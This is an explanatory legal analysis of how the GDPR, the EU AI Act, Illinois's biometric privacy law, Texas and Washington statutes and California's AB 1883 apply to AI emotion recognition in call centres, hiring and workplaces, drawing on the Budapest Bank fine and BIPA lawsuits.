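The authority discovered the practice while dealing with another matter and opened a case on its own initiative in 2021. Its investigation covered the period from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to September 2021. Throughout that period, callers had no reason to suspect that the bank was assessing their moods.

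### Why the analysis was illegal

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. One is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without consent unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh its own. The bank claimed legitimate interests in keeping customers and operating efficiently.

The bank first argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. This failed because each call had a unique number that the bank could link to a customer. The bank then had to show that it had weighed its interests against those of the callers, and the authority found that it had not properly done so. It had treated two quite different interests as one, established that the analysis served them, and largely ignored the callers' side. Its own impact assessment had classed the processing as high-risk, partly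 because it could be used to profile or score people, but proposed no serious way to reduce the risk. The authority pointed out that producing a document does not in itself meet a company's obligations. Without a valid weighing of interests, the bank had no legal basis for the processing.

According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), the authority also criticised the software's failure to predict emotions accurately, and thought that companies could justify using AI to assess people's emotions only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients. An inaccurate tool is hard to defend as a proportionate intrusion. More accurate software would weaken this objection, but not the objections to secrecy and to the lack of any way to refuse.

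Two of the authority's findings could matter beyond call centres. The first is that measuring customer satisfaction served a marketing purpose, because the bank's aim was to retain customers. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using their data for it. If other authorities followed this reading, anyone could opt out of emotion analysis that a company uses to sell them things or keep them as customers.

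The second finding was that the bank made automated decisions. The bank denied this because employees chose whom to call, but the authority disagreed because the ranking influenced their choice. Lewis Silkin calls this finding questionable because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That is a fair criticism under Article 22, but the authority did not list that article among the breaches, so the fine did not depend on it. The Court of Justice has since taken a broad view too, holding in the SCHUFA case in 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender draws strongly.

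The authority found that the bank had broken the GDPR's rules on lawfulness, transparency and the right to object, as well as its requirements to collect data for specific purposes and to build data protection into systems from the start.

### The order and the fine

The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, to inform callers properly, and to give them a working right to object to any voice analysis that continued. The law firm CMS notes in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* that the authority did not find AI analysis of customer calls illegal in itself. The bank could presumably have kept searching calls for keywords if it had told callers and respected their objections.

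It is less clear whether the bank could ever have resumed the emotion analysis. Lewis Silkin describes the order as conditional on the bank finding a valid legal basis and redoing its assessments. CMS thought the authority was hinting that only informed consent, freely and actively given, could support this kind of processing. That standard would be hard for a bank's phone line to meet, because consent is not freely given if refusing means worse service. The bank would have to help callers who refused as quickly as those who agreed.

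The fine was still the largest under the GDPR in Hungary in May 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). It was about two and a half times the total fines the authority imposed in 2025. But €650,000 is a modest sum for a bank, and the order to stop probably mattered more. The decision does not bind regulators in other countries. In 2025 the Hungarian authority also reviewed how banks use AI, including how they check the accuracy of their models.

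### Why a voice can be ordinary data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive categories of data, including data on health and religious beliefs and some biometric data. A company cannot rely on its legitimate interests alone to use such data. It needs explicit consent or must meet one of a few other exceptions. Emotions are not among the protected categories, and the Hungarian authority did not treat the voice data as biometric data under Article 9 either. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the authority treated the data as ordinary personal data that deserved closer scrutiny because of the risks of AI.

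The authority did not discuss this choice in its annual report, but the GDPR's definition of biometric data probably explains it. Measurements of someone's body or behaviour are biometric data only if they allow or confirm unique identification of that person, and Article 9 covers them only when a company uses them for that purpose. Budapest Bank analysed voices to find out how callers felt, and could already identify the callers from its call records. Article 9 would have applied if the bank had used voiceprints to verify callers' identities. The GDPR is therefore stricter about using a voice to verify a customer's identity than about using it to detect her emotions.

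The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such requirement, so measurements of a caller's tone can be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR. If a court read the requirement into the AI Act, many systems could fall outside both its rules on customers and its workplace ban.

Emotion data can still come under Article 9 if they reveal something about health. In the same annual report, the Hungarian authority discussed a shop camera that records a customer walking with crutches. The shop does not process health data merely by filming her, but it does if it uses the footage to draw conclusions about customers' health. By the same logic, a bank would be processing health data if it inferred depression from a caller's voice, but not if it inferred a bad mood. A score for "low mood" would be somewhere in between, and the software's vendor would have a good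 reason to avoid medical words.

Ordinary personal data is a very wide category. The GDPR covers a customer's words as well as her voice if the company can link them to her, and would apply equally to emails and chatbot conversations. In this respect, it covers more than the AI Act.

### The same call centre under the AI Act

If a bank ran the same system today, the AI Act would split it into parts and treat each one differently:

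| What the software analyses | Under the GDPR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in the caller's tone | Needs a legal basis, information and a right to object | Requires notice now and becomes subject to high-risk duties in December 2027 |
| Emotion in the caller's words | Same | Falls outside the definition of emotion recognition |
| Emotion in the agent's tone | Same, with a separate weighing of interests because the agent is a subordinate | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
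| Emotion in the agent's words | Same | Falls outside the ban, though software that evaluates workers can be high-risk on other grounds |

Budapest Bank's software looked for words on a fixed list, which is a crude way to detect a mood. A bank that used a language model to analyse call transcripts instead of voices might learn more about its callers. It might also have fewer duties under the AI Act if a court treated the transcripts as text.

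### What the notice has to contain

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system, in this case the bank, to inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change (Ravia and Hammer, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The Commission issued its non-binding interpretation on 20 July 2026 in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*.

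The duty to inform people covers analysis after the event as well as in real time, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). A bank that analyses the day's calls at night must therefore inform its callers too. It may choose the format, such as a written notice, an icon, a spoken announcement or a combination. But people must be able to notice the information, understand it easily and tell it apart from whatever surrounds it, so a line deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

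The notice must come no later than a person's first exposure to the system. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives the examples of a pop-up before a game that captures the player's expressions, and a sign where cameras record people's faces. For a phone line, the obvious solution is a sentence at the start of the call. This would take only a few seconds, so Budapest Bank's worry about long introductions seems rather weak. The more sensible reading is that exposure begins with the call, even if a company that runs its analysis overnight might argue that it begins only then. A notice after the call would come too late for the caller to hang up or watch what she says.

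An exception covers systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards. A bank could not easily rely on it for a system that measures customer satisfaction, but it might try to for one that listens for signs of fraud. It would still need a law that permitted the system.

Article 50(3) requires the bank to reveal that the system is operating, but not what it concluded about a particular caller, how often it is wrong or what the bank will do with the result. It also doesn't require the bank to offer a line without the software. The GDPR fills some of these gaps by requiring companies to explain why they use personal data, how long they keep it and what rights people have. Stephenson Harwood notes that a company can often combine the two notices, but stresses that giving notice does not make the use lawful. For example, an employer that illegally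 monitors its employees' moods is still breaking the ban even if it tells them about the system.

A company that fails to give notice faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

### High-risk duties from December 2027

Point 1(c) of Annex III to the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Providers of some listed systems can show that the risk is in fact small, but not if the system profiles people, which the Hungarian authority found Budapest Bank's system did. The vendor has the main duties. It must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The bank, as deployer, must have competent staff oversee the system and monitor how it works.

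These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For the 16 months in between, the AI Act entitles callers to know about emotion recognition, but nobody has to show that the system meets the Act's standards. The postponement may also have longer effects, because Article 111(2) exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells a call-centre tool before December 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to comply.

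The duties for high-risk systems mainly address error rather than exploitation. A vendor has to consider foreseeable misuse. But if a bank used a well-tested system to find anxious callers and offer them a loan, other rules, such as those on unfair commercial practices, would have to cover the offer.

### An attempt at self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tests one way a vendor could show that an emotion recognition system meets these requirements. It applies an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's emotions. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

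The researchers first rebuilt the installation's model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It chose the right label 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But further testing showed that its confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, was only about 27%, barely higher than for the other labels. The researchers also could not check whether it treated groups of people equally, because the training photographs came without information on age, sex or race.

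They then built a larger model, added photographs and used software to label the people in them by age group, sex and race. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum they had set, and confidence rose to 79%. The model was right for about 70% of women and 66% of men. It was right for nearly 70% of white people and 62% of African Americans, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. They therefore concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

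Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but a model that is 79% confident on average and right 68% of the time is overconfident, so an operator who relied on its confidence scores would trust it too much. The 68% is also only the share of photographs on which the model's answer matched the label.

For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%. The researchers left this as a known limitation because they could not find enough photographs to fix it and older people were not the installation's main audience. They say other uses would require a solution before certification. A bank would need one, since it has many customers over 70.

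The exercise helped the researchers find faults and build a better model, but it could not show that the system complied with the AI Act. They had time to assess only two of the six areas, and they were assessing their own work. More fundamentally, the Act relies on harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In January 2026 these standards were unfinished and overdue, and the Fraunhofer catalogue cannot replace them.

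The missing standards affect who may assess an emotion recognition system, as well as how. Under Article 43(1) of the Act, a provider can choose to assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or, failing those, common specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists, it must go to an independent assessment body. A provider that wants to avoid outside inspection therefore has to wait for the standards, which gives the companies that help write them an interest in making them easy to meet.

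### Whether notice helps people who cannot refuse

Until the high-risk duties begin, the AI Act mainly gives a bank's customers notice, which they may be able to do little about. Suppose a woman's card stops working while she is abroad. She phones her bank and hears that software will analyse her voice to estimate her mood. If she hangs up, she has no access to money. The bank doesn't have to offer a line without the software, and its competitors may use it too.

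It may even make her call more unpleasant, because she now has to think about how she sounds. If she guesses that the bank calls angry customers back first, she might decide to shout. If enough customers did this, the ranking would become unreliable, and those who stayed polite would wait longer.

Notice is more useful when people can act on it. A player who dislikes a game that reads her face can play another, but for someone who needs her bank, notice would have to come with a right to refuse the analysis and still get help, which the GDPR can provide and Article 50(3) does not. The Hungarian authority also said that a right to object means little once the processing is over, especially if the processing is short or happens only once. Budapest Bank's software ran at night, so an agent could in principle have marked a recording for exclusion during the day, but the bank had built no such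 option.

The best defence of notice is that it makes complaints possible, so it can help even if it doesn't affect the individual caller's choice. None of Budapest Bank's customers could complain about an analysis they had never heard of, and the authority found out only because it was looking into something else. By contrast, the same annual report describes a telephone campaign that the Hungarian party Jobbik ran during the pandemic. People knew about the calls because they received them, and more than a hundred complained to the authority, many of whom had already said that they did not want such calls. The complaints led to an investigation, although Jobbik received no fine.

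A spoken notice would make emotion recognition a little more like those calls. One annoyed customer in ten thousand might write to a regulator, a consumer group or a newspaper, and that could be enough to start an investigation that protects the rest. According to McCann FitzGerald, authorities can investigate breaches of Article 50 after a complaint or on their own initiative. A customer could also take the notice to a data protection authority and ask what legal basis the bank has. For now, going to the data protection authority is more promising, since a bank that has given proper notice has already done what Article 50(3) requires.

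This reply depends on companies giving the notice. Companies that give it expose themselves to complaints, while a bank that doesn't is about as hard to catch as Budapest Bank was. The larger fines may persuade some banks that withholding the notice is too risky.

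## Illinois biometric privacy law and software that reads faces and voices

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets people sue a company that has scanned their face or voice without permission. They can sue for a fixed sum and do not have to wait for a regulator to act. The Act never mentions emotions, but it has led to several lawsuits over emotion recognition.

Illinois legislators were thinking about identity theft when they passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). In its opening findings, they mention finger scans at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias, and point out that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

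### What the Act requires

BIPA protects a closed list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify a person. Photographs, writing samples and physical descriptions do not count as biometric identifiers.

Before a company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long. It must then obtain a written release, which can be an electronic signature. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it needs consent to disclose them, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. It may not sell, lease, trade or "otherwise profit from" the data, even with the person's consent.

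A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. They do not need to have lost anything, because the Illinois Supreme Court has held that people can sue over a purely technical violation even if nobody misused their data, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Class Action Year in Review* explains.

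BIPA regulates the measurement of a face or voice but not the inferences drawn from it, which is an important limit for emotion recognition. A company that scans an applicant's face without a release breaks the law whether or not its software concludes that she is anxious. If she has signed a release, BIPA does not restrict the conclusion, however wrong it is, or what the company does with it.

The list also leaves out most of the signals that can reveal emotion, including heart rate, gait, typing rhythm, brain activity and written words. An Illinois employer could therefore give office staff wristbands that track their anxiety, which the EU bans, without having to comply with BIPA. BIPA also exempts government bodies, information from patients in health care settings, and financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. An Illinois bank covered by that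 exemption could run Budapest Bank's software on its callers, who would have no claim under BIPA.

### Job interviews and sales videos

HireVue, a Utah company that was also the subject of a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, sells software that employers use to record video interviews and, as an optional extra, to assess candidates with AI. Job applicants in Illinois sued it in January 2022. The original complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* alleged that the software drew "thousands of data points" from each interview to assess qualities including emotional intelligence, and that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's employability score. The legal claim concerned the collection of face data rather than the scoring. The applicants argued that HireVue had to collect their face geometry to assess their expressions, and that it had done so without the notice and consent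 that BIPA requires.

HireVue replied that its scans were not biometric identifiers. In February 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected this argument in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), because BIPA lists face geometry and the applicants had alleged that HireVue collected it. The judge also rejected the argument that a separate Illinois law on AI video interviews had displaced BIPA, since a company can comply with both. The judge let most of the case go ahead.

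The applicants lost their claim that HireVue had profited from their biometric data by charging employers for its software. The judge held that selling software that analyses faces is different from selling or profiting from the data themselves. On that reading, the one part of BIPA that consent cannot waive does not apply to the ordinary business of selling emotion recognition software.

The ruling addressed only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. HireVue disputed many of them. A former executive declared that most customers did not use the assessment tool and that only one of the six plaintiffs had been interviewed with it, but the judge could not consider this evidence at that stage. The applicants' second amended complaint survived another motion to dismiss in late 2025. In January 2026, the three remaining applicants dropped the case by agreement with the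 company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). No court decided how the software worked or whether its use broke the law.

An earlier case concerned emotion recognition more directly. Lori Wilk's employer required her to record sales presentations and upload them to Brainshark's software, which analysed salespeople's faces to help managers coach them. In *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc* (2021), she alleged that Brainshark scanned her facial geometry to perform its "emotion analysis function" and shared the results with her employer. The judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2022 (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2022). Even here, the emotion analysis mainly helped to explain why Brainshark would have scanned her face. The claim would have been much the same if the software had measured her face to estimate her age.

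### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

Voice analysis is a harder case because BIPA does not define "voiceprint". Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's after ordering from an AI voice assistant at a drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, in 2020. He alleged that the assistant measured his pitch, volume and speech duration, worked out his age, accent and nationality, and recognised returning customers.

In the January 2022 opinion in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (FindLaw), the judge wrote that pitch, volume, duration, accent and speech pattern are not individually voiceprints, because none of them is enough to identify one person. This probably helps vendors of voice-based emotion software, which infers anger or boredom from roughly these features. But the judge let the claim over collection proceed because Carpenter had also alleged that the system identified customers, and added that a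 company can break the law by collecting a voiceprint that merely *could* identify someone.

McDonald's then argued that its system recognised speech but could not identify who was speaking. Shortly afterwards the two sides agreed to end the suit, according to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023). Jones Day, which represented McDonald's, presents this as a vindication, but the judge never ruled on the argument.

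A federal court in California has since taken the idea of what a company "could" do much further. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a Facebook user from Illinois alleged that Meta had collected her voiceprint when she used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta answered that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In 2026, the judge refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial, and wrote that "BIPA applies if it could". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that there was evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and probabilistic matching. The judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

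If other courts follow *Delgado*, a call centre that measures callers' tone and stores the results with their account details could be at legal risk. The reasoning has a weakness, because a company may know who is calling from the phone number alone, even if its voice measurements could not identify anyone. Meta made a similar objection in June 2026 when it asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). It argued that a recording should not count as a voiceprint just because a company has the means to turn it into something else.

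Two Illinois residents sued Walmart in August 2026, alleging that an AI system on its phone lines measures callers' pitch, cadence and tone to build a mathematical template of each voice (TechRepublic, *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls*, 2026). Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* lists the analysis of emotion, engagement and sentiment among the common targets of BIPA claims, but notes that courts have often not settled the legal theories behind them.

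### Software that cannot identify anyone

A vendor could try to stay outside BIPA by building a system that doesn't store a template, a set of measurements it could use to recognise the same person again. For example, a camera might estimate a person's boredom from their face within a fraction of a second, then discard everything but the estimate.

A 2024 ruling supports this approach. X Corp., which owns the social network X, used a tool called PhotoDNA to detect nude images by converting each picture into a digital signature, or "hash". A user argued that this amounted to scanning the faces in the pictures. The court dismissed his claim because the tool performed no facial recognition and because nobody could use the hash to re-identify him (Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024)). The reasoning about re-identification could help a vendor of emotion software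 a great deal, but the reasoning about facial recognition would help less, because software that tracks eyebrows and lips does measure faces.

Researchers can test whether a model that classifies faces can also recognise them. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, examined 14 models, including age estimators, models that predict traits such as emotion, and a real face recognition system for comparison. He checked whether the numbers that each model computes internally from a photograph could show that two photographs were of the same person. American federal guidelines for identity checks allow at most one false match in 10,000. Marshalkin mainly used a more lenient limit of one in 100, and the age estimators still fell far short of a usable system. An additional component, which he trained to look for identity in what the age estimators had computed, also did poorly on the harder photographs.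 Marshalkin discloses that he works for a company that sells age estimation. His conclusion is about age, so an emotion model would need its own test.

Even a perfect result might not protect a vendor in Illinois. Marshalkin himself observes that courts applying BIPA have asked whether a company extracted facial geometry, regardless of its purpose. The HireVue ruling fits that description, but the X Corp. ruling does not fit it well. Until a higher court chooses between the two rulings, a vendor whose software measures faces but cannot recognise them has a decent argument but still runs a considerable risk of liability.

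Either test poses a problem for anyone who wants BIPA to restrain emotion recognition. If the Act covers only systems that can identify people, it does not cover a billboard that detects which passers-by look lonely and changes its advertisement accordingly, as long as it never recognises anyone. If the Act covers any system that measures a face, it covers the billboard, but also a camera app that measures a face only to place cartoon ears on it.

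A vendor may also avoid liability if the data never reach it. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). The same reasoning might protect vendors whose software infers emotions entirely on the user's phone.

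### How much a violation costs

Suppose an employer interviews 500 applicants three times each, and its software scans their faces every time without a valid release. The damages depend on whether the law counts scans or people:

| | Per scan (1,500 scans) | Per person (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, $1,000 each | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Intentional or reckless, $5,000 each | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |

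For a while, it seemed that companies might owe damages under the law for every scan. The hamburger chain White Castle had its workers, including Latrina Cothron, scan their fingerprints to use its computer system. In 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. The court was deciding whether Cothron had sued in time, but its ruling also affected potential damages, which White Castle said could exceed $17 billion. The court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability", suggested that judges could award less than the full amount, and invited the legislature to clarify its intentions.

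The legislature did so in an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover damages at most once for the collection. In the example, damages for negligent scanning fall from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. They could rise if the software took a voiceprint as well as a face scan, since these are different identifiers. They could also rise if the company passed the scans to someone else without consent, which is a separate violation.

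The amendment does not say whether it applies to cases that had already begun. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (April 2026), three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided that it does. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. If the violations were intentional, he alone could have claimed $7.5 million under the old reading of the law, but he can claim $5,000 under the amendment. The court reasoned that Illinois applies changes to remedies retroactively, and that the legislature had changed only what a person can recover, not companies' duties.

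Illinois courts could still disagree with this ruling, because a federal court can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would interpret Illinois law. No Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* came out. The law firm also notes that smaller claims may no longer meet the thresholds for federal court. Most class actions must involve more than $5 million, and only the largest of the four sums in the table does. The ruling could therefore send some cases to state courts, which do not have to follow it.

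### Whether the damages are out of proportion

Businesses have long complained that BIPA makes them pay enormous sums for harmless mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents American companies, joined the Clay case to urge the court to limit recovery. For example, an employer that forgets a form can owe $1,000 to every worker who used its time clock, even if it kept the data safe and deleted them on schedule, and every worker knew the clock was scanning their finger.

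The case for fixed damages is that the harm is real but hard to value in money. An applicant whom software has wrongly marked as cold or nervous will probably never find out, and could not prove her losses if she did. If she could claim only proven losses, no lawyer would take the case, and companies would have little reason to ask for permission. That justifies some fixed sum, but not multiplying it by the number of times a truck driver passes through a gate, so the 2024 amendment seems a sensible correction.

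The amendment weakens the incentive to obey the law, however. The plaintiffs in the Clay case argued that a company that has already broken the law now has no financial reason to stop. The court replied that every change to a remedy affects behaviour, which is true but does not really answer the objection. Some incentive remains, because new employees and applicants still add to what the company owes and a judge can order it to stop.

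The sums at stake can still be very large. Apple faces a class action worth up to $32.5 billion over face scans on iPhones, after the Seventh Circuit refused to hear its appeal against class certification (Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). Experts expect most cases to become cheaper to settle, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

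The Act's damages are also badly matched to the harm emotion recognition can cause. The Act sets the same $1,000 for a scan that opens a locker as for one that helps decide whether a person gets a job, and a company with signed releases owes nothing in either case.

### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but they leave enforcement to the state attorney general. The Texas law lists the same kinds of identifier as BIPA. It requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose, but neither the notice nor the consent has to be in writing. The maximum penalty in Texas is $25,000 per violation, five times the higher Illinois figure, and the money goes to the state.

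Texas has shown that a single official can obtain more than most class actions do. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over its biometric practices, compared with $68.5 million in a 2023 settlement of Illinois claims over Instagram. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers who are suing Meta, gives both figures. Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* mentions a settlement of similar size that Google reached with Texas in 2025, but that deal also resolved claims about location tracking and private browsing, and neither Texas case was about emotions.

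An attorney general has to choose whom to sue, and a giant technology company is a more tempting target than a regional call centre. Texas has also made its law less useful against emotion recognition. Since January 2026, an amendment has exempted the processing of biometric identifiers in developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A vendor whose software only infers moods would have a strong argument that it is exempt.

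Washington's 2017 law is narrow. It applies to companies that enter biometric identifiers in a database for a commercial purpose, and covers only data used to identify a specific individual. It also excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, the sources that most emotion recognition software relies on. The law has led to no well-known settlement like those in Texas. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) is more promising because it covers health information that a company infers from other data and lets consumers sue. It could apply to software that infers depression from a voice, but it does not protect people in their role as employees.

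### Consent when a job is at stake

All three states rely heavily on consent, mainly to the advantage of people who might otherwise be scanned secretly, because it makes such scanning legally risky. Budapest Bank analysed callers' voices for years without telling them, and a retailer that took voiceprints in the same way in Illinois could face a claim from every caller. BIPA is also stricter than the EU's duty to inform people about emotion recognition. It requires written notice and a release before the scan, so an announcement at the start of a call would not satisfy it. Vague notices are risky too, since a court took a strict view of how specific the notice must be in a case about Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, according to Maatman and Zmick in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*.

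But a company can meet these duties with a routine form. A county judge found that Samsara, which sells cameras that monitor truck drivers, had done enough by giving its customers a sample consent form and requiring them by contract to certify that their drivers had signed (Ogletree Deakins). Samsara did not have to ask the drivers itself. This is practical because the employer knows the drivers, but it means the request comes from someone who can fire them.

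BIPA permits that pressure. Its definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can lawfully tell its staff to agree or leave. An applicant is in a similar position, because the employer can interview someone else if she refuses. If she has been out of work for months and receives a link to a video interview, she will click "I agree". The form might state that software will measure her face to assess her emotional intelligence, but it need not state how often the software is wrong or what score she receives.

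For this reason, the EU's workplace ban applies even when workers consent. Illinois could give applicants more choice by requiring employers to offer an ordinary interview to anyone who refuses the scan. Applicants who agree would still have no protection against what the employer does with a correct inference. A release covers the scan, and an emotion score that nobody uses to identify the applicant is probably not "biometric information". The law's ban on selling biometric data therefore might not stop a company from selling a list of the applicants who seemed most desperate for work.

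## California's 2026 ban on AI that reads workers' emotions

California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI to infer how their employees feel. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The ban has no exception for consent, whereas an employer in Illinois may scan an employee's face for signs of emotion once she has signed a release.

The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless they contain an urgency clause or set their own date. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, has no urgency clause and sets no date. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives the same effective date.

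### Whom and what the ban covers

The law forbids employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on their employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data.

The law defines an employer as any person or public body that employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even through an agent. The definition explicitly includes state agencies, public universities, cities, school districts, labour contractors and the businesses that hire through them. The law therefore protects government staff, unlike the Illinois biometric law, which exempts public bodies.

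A workplace surveillance tool is almost anything, such as a camera, that collects data about employees, including their communications, behaviour and biometrics. The definition excludes direct observation by a person, such as a supervisor noticing that a cashier looks miserable.

Neural data means information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. The ban applies to collecting this data, so an employer can violate it by recording brain waves with an AI headset, even if nobody infers anyone's mood from them.

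The law does not protect independent contractors, who include many of California's ride-hailing and delivery drivers. It defines an employee as someone an employer employs, so job applicants also seem to fall outside it. If so, employers could score applicants' expressions in video interviews, a practice the EU ban forbids, according to the European Commission. The California ban applies only to employers, so vendors can keep selling emotion recognition software in the state.

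California's ban could extend further than its drafters may have intended, because the tool must operate on employees but the emotional state need only be "an individual's". Read literally, the ban covers a call centre that infers only its callers' anger and uses the results to rank its agents, since the tool collects data on agents and infers somebody's emotions. The EU ban does not seem to cover this case. A court might well decide, though, that "an individual" in California's ban means the employee.

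### How the bill narrowed

Isaac Bryan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1883, had proposed a wider bill, AB 1221, the year before. According to Proskauer's *Somebody's Watching Me* (2025), that bill would also have stopped employers from disciplining people on surveillance data alone and let workers correct the data. AB 1883 left those rules out but still began as a much broader bill than the one Newsom signed. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which reproduces the successive versions, shows these changes:

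| Version (2026) | Main content or change |
|---|---|
| March | Bans tools that use emotion or gait recognition, collect neural data, or use facial recognition except to unlock devices and doors; also bans inferring legally protected activity or status |
| 13 April | Replaces most of the list of technologies with a list of forbidden uses; adds a safety clause |
| 18 May | Limits the facial recognition ban to inferences for firing, "deactivation" or discipline; adds a federal exemption |
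| 2 July | Drops gait, facial recognition, protected activity and protected status; limits the ban to AI; loosens the safety clause |
| 13 August | Drops independent contractors and workers' right to sue |
| 21 August | Bans using tools *for* inferring emotions, rather than using tools *capable of* it; lets the Labor Commissioner enforce the law instead of requiring it |

The July cuts removed a protection for union organising. The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, had told legislators about Perceptyx, a company that claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" from employee surveys and other information. An index of which groups are likely to unionise predicts what people will do, so an employer could probably use one without breaking the final ban, although other labour laws might forbid it.

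The March version of the bill defined emotion recognition technology as AI that analyses biometric data and physical state to "infer, predict, or modify" a worker's emotional and behavioural state. Legislators deleted this definition in the April amendment, which removed the bill's only reference to changing how workers feel. Software that kept drivers at work by making them anxious about a missed earnings target would not break the final ban unless it also inferred their emotions.

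But the deleted definition had also limited the ban to signals such as facial expressions, tone of voice, heart rate and skin conductance. The April amendments widened the bill in this respect, because the ban on inferring emotions no longer depended on the type of data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for legislators, however, presents the amendments as a tightening of the bill.

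The change from "capable of" to "for" probably saved employers from an unworkable rule. A general-purpose model in an office program can guess a colleague's mood from a message if someone asks it to. Under the earlier wording, an employer might have broken the law just by using such a program to monitor work. Under the final wording, legality depends on what the employer does with the program. This is also clearer than the EU ban about transcription tools that can also infer emotions. However, an investigator has to prove that someone used the tool to infer emotions.

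### Software that scores chat messages for mood

Suppose a company buys software that scans employees' messages on the office chat platform. A language model gives each person a mood score, and managers receive a weekly list of those who seem demoralised. Under the Commission's interpretation, the EU ban does not cover this because the software analyses text rather than biometric data.

California's law appears to cover the software. The company is an employer, and the software counts as a workplace surveillance tool because it collects employees' communications by means other than a person's direct observation. It also uses AI, which the law defines broadly enough to include a language model. A score for how demoralised a named person seems is an inference about that person's emotional state. Neither the definitions nor the ban requires the inference to come from a face, voice or heartbeat.

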